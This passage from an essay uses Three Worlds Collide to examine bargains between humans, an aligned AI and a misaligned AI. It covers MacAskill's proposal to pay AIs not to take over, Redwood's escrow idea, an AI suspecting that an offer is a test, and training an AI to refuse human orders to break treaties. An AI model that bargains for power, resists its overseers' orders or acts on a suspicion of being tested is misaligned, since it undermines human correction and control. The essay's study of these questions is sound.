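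Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In the first, humans keep the agreement and the Superhappies begin to remake them. In the second, the ship's Confessor, whose job is to step in if an officer goes insane, knocks Akon unconscious. Akon is sane, but he "would keep his word once he gave it". The crew then blow up the star Huygens to cut the only route to Earth. Fifteen billion people live in that system, and they have three hours and forty-one minutes to leave, which isn't long enough to evacuate even a tenth of the planet's children. Eight hours would have been enough to evacuate everyone, but the crew won't risk the Superhappies arriving first.

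The second ending would be the "True Ending" only if a reader thought of it before Yudkowsky posted the first, and readers did. Many readers still preferred the first ending, which is one of the most common reactions to the story according to All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that he had made the Superhappies as nice as a species could be while still being irrevocably opposed to human values, and that some readers had ended up agreeing with them.

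The case for trade favors the first ending, at least if the alternative is conquest, but the terms may be poor. A reader of the chapter *Three Worlds Decide* objected that humans would be giving up their identity in return for alien art and jokes that were worth almost nothing to them. Another asked what would happen if the Superhappies met one species after another that wanted to change them in the same direction. A species that compromises with every species it meets could end up with none of its original values.

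Margalit's rule doesn't clearly forbid the deal either, because the deal would end one of the worst cruelties in the story and the Superhappies don't want to humiliate anybody. If anything is wrong with the deal, it is that the Superhappies override people's choices about their own lives. Carlsmith's distinction fits this objection better, because under it outsiders may rescue the Babyeaters' children but should leave harmless differences alone.

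The Superhappies answer that human children don't share the philosophies that find value in pain, and only cry for it to stop. To them, a human child with a broken finger is also a victim in someone else's territory. One reader suggested that humans could have pain switched off by default and turn it on if they wanted. This would protect children while leaving adults a choice, and it is closer to what a liberal would ask for than either of the story's endings.

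In the second ending, the crew escapes the deal by killing billions of innocent people. Anyone who rejects the deal because of an absolute prohibition would probably also prohibit this. The crew justifies it by its consequences, because they think the loss of Huygens is smaller than the loss of human nature everywhere. Some readers doubted that reasoning, since the Superhappies might find another route to Earth. Yudkowsky replied that this was extremely unlikely in the world of the story.

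Another reader proposed threatening to destroy the star that the Superhappies needed to cross to reach the Babyeaters. The Superhappies would then have to leave humanity alone to save the Babyeater children. The threat might work because they care about those children more than anything else. The plan puts the Superhappies in the position of an aligned AI that cares about a war's victims, and makes humans the extortionists.

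The humans escape by breaking their word, which works because the Superhappies are bad at detecting lies. A rival that knew humans kept a Confessor on board would ask for much stronger guarantees. Ord notes that strict rules against lying and breaking promises can make someone a better partner in moral trade. Someone who judges each act by its consequences would often have to break a bargain that nobody could enforce. P could therefore gain from a firm commitment to honesty, as long as S could see it.

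### Who may agree for humanity?

Akon decides the future of his species with a handful of officers, without consulting the people of Huygens. An aligned AI could end up in a similar position. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, an aligned AI gives up three-quarters of the universe beyond Earth under a treaty that world leaders don't fully understand.

In an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, argued against letting any single actor settle such questions. He thinks any one actor probably has mistaken moral views, even after reflection. He also thinks people who gain total power tend to be worse than average and lose the equals who might have corrected them. He would rather have several democracies build superintelligence together than have one do it alone, partly because they are unlikely to all become authoritarian. He thinks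 people should set up a process that lets later generations experiment and change course, as the US Constitutional Convention did, rather than fix a final vision of a good future now.

A permanent treaty with S would prevent most of those experiments. Future generations can't consent to it, and most people alive today might not have time to. But refusing to sign is also a decision made on their behalf, and it could kill them. P could try to divide only what both AIs need during the next century and leave the distant galaxies for a later treaty, after humans have had time to debate it. S might well object. If it values all metal equally, nearly everything it wants is in those galaxies. It would also have to trust that P won't be much stronger when the talks resume.

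The problem is far smaller if humans make the deal early, while the AI is weak. In MacAskill's example, an AI that values every extra dollar equally and has a 50% chance of taking over a world economy worth about a quadrillion dollars would want at least $500 trillion to cooperate. An AI with a 1% chance would want $10 trillion, and one with a chance of one in a billion billion would settle for a tenth of a cent. He suggests training AIs to be risk-averse, so that even fairly powerful ones would prefer a modest, certain payment. No existing institution has a clear right to sign away half the universe, but an elected government could authorize a modest payment in the ordinary way.

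Humans would also have to persuade the AI that they would pay, which Redwood Research regards as the main obstacle. An AI isn't a legal person and can't sue, so the essay proposes a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests legally and without endangering humanity. Most of the payment would stay in escrow until there were better tools for checking whether the AI had cooperated. MacAskill adds that the AI might suspect the whole offer was a test, since people control nearly everything it sees.

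### When humans can overrule their AI

If humans can shut P down or change its goals, S has to bargain with them as well as with P. Dai doubted in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that such an AI could merge with one like S, and it's easy to see why. If humans kept the power to shut down the successor, they could end its production of staples at any time. If they gave up that power, they could never correct a mistake in the successor's goals, including one about what humans want.

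A partition is easier to combine with human control, because humans can keep their authority over P while S keeps its own territory and weapons. S would still have to consider the chance that a future government orders P to break the treaty. Under the deal that gives S 47% of the stock, S could tolerate up to about a 32% chance of a breach, even if the breach would leave it with nothing. Above that level, S would do better to fight at once.

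Humans could reassure S by training P to refuse any order to break a treaty that humans had properly approved. MacAskill describes a spectrum from an AI as obedient as a hammer to one with entirely its own goals, and notes that current models already refuse some requests. A P that refused to break treaties would be a little further along this spectrum than current models. But it might also refuse to break a treaty after humans discovered that S was torturing its workers, or that P had misunderstood what humans were giving away. Before signing, humans would have to decide which discoveries would let them overrule P, and S would have to accept the list.
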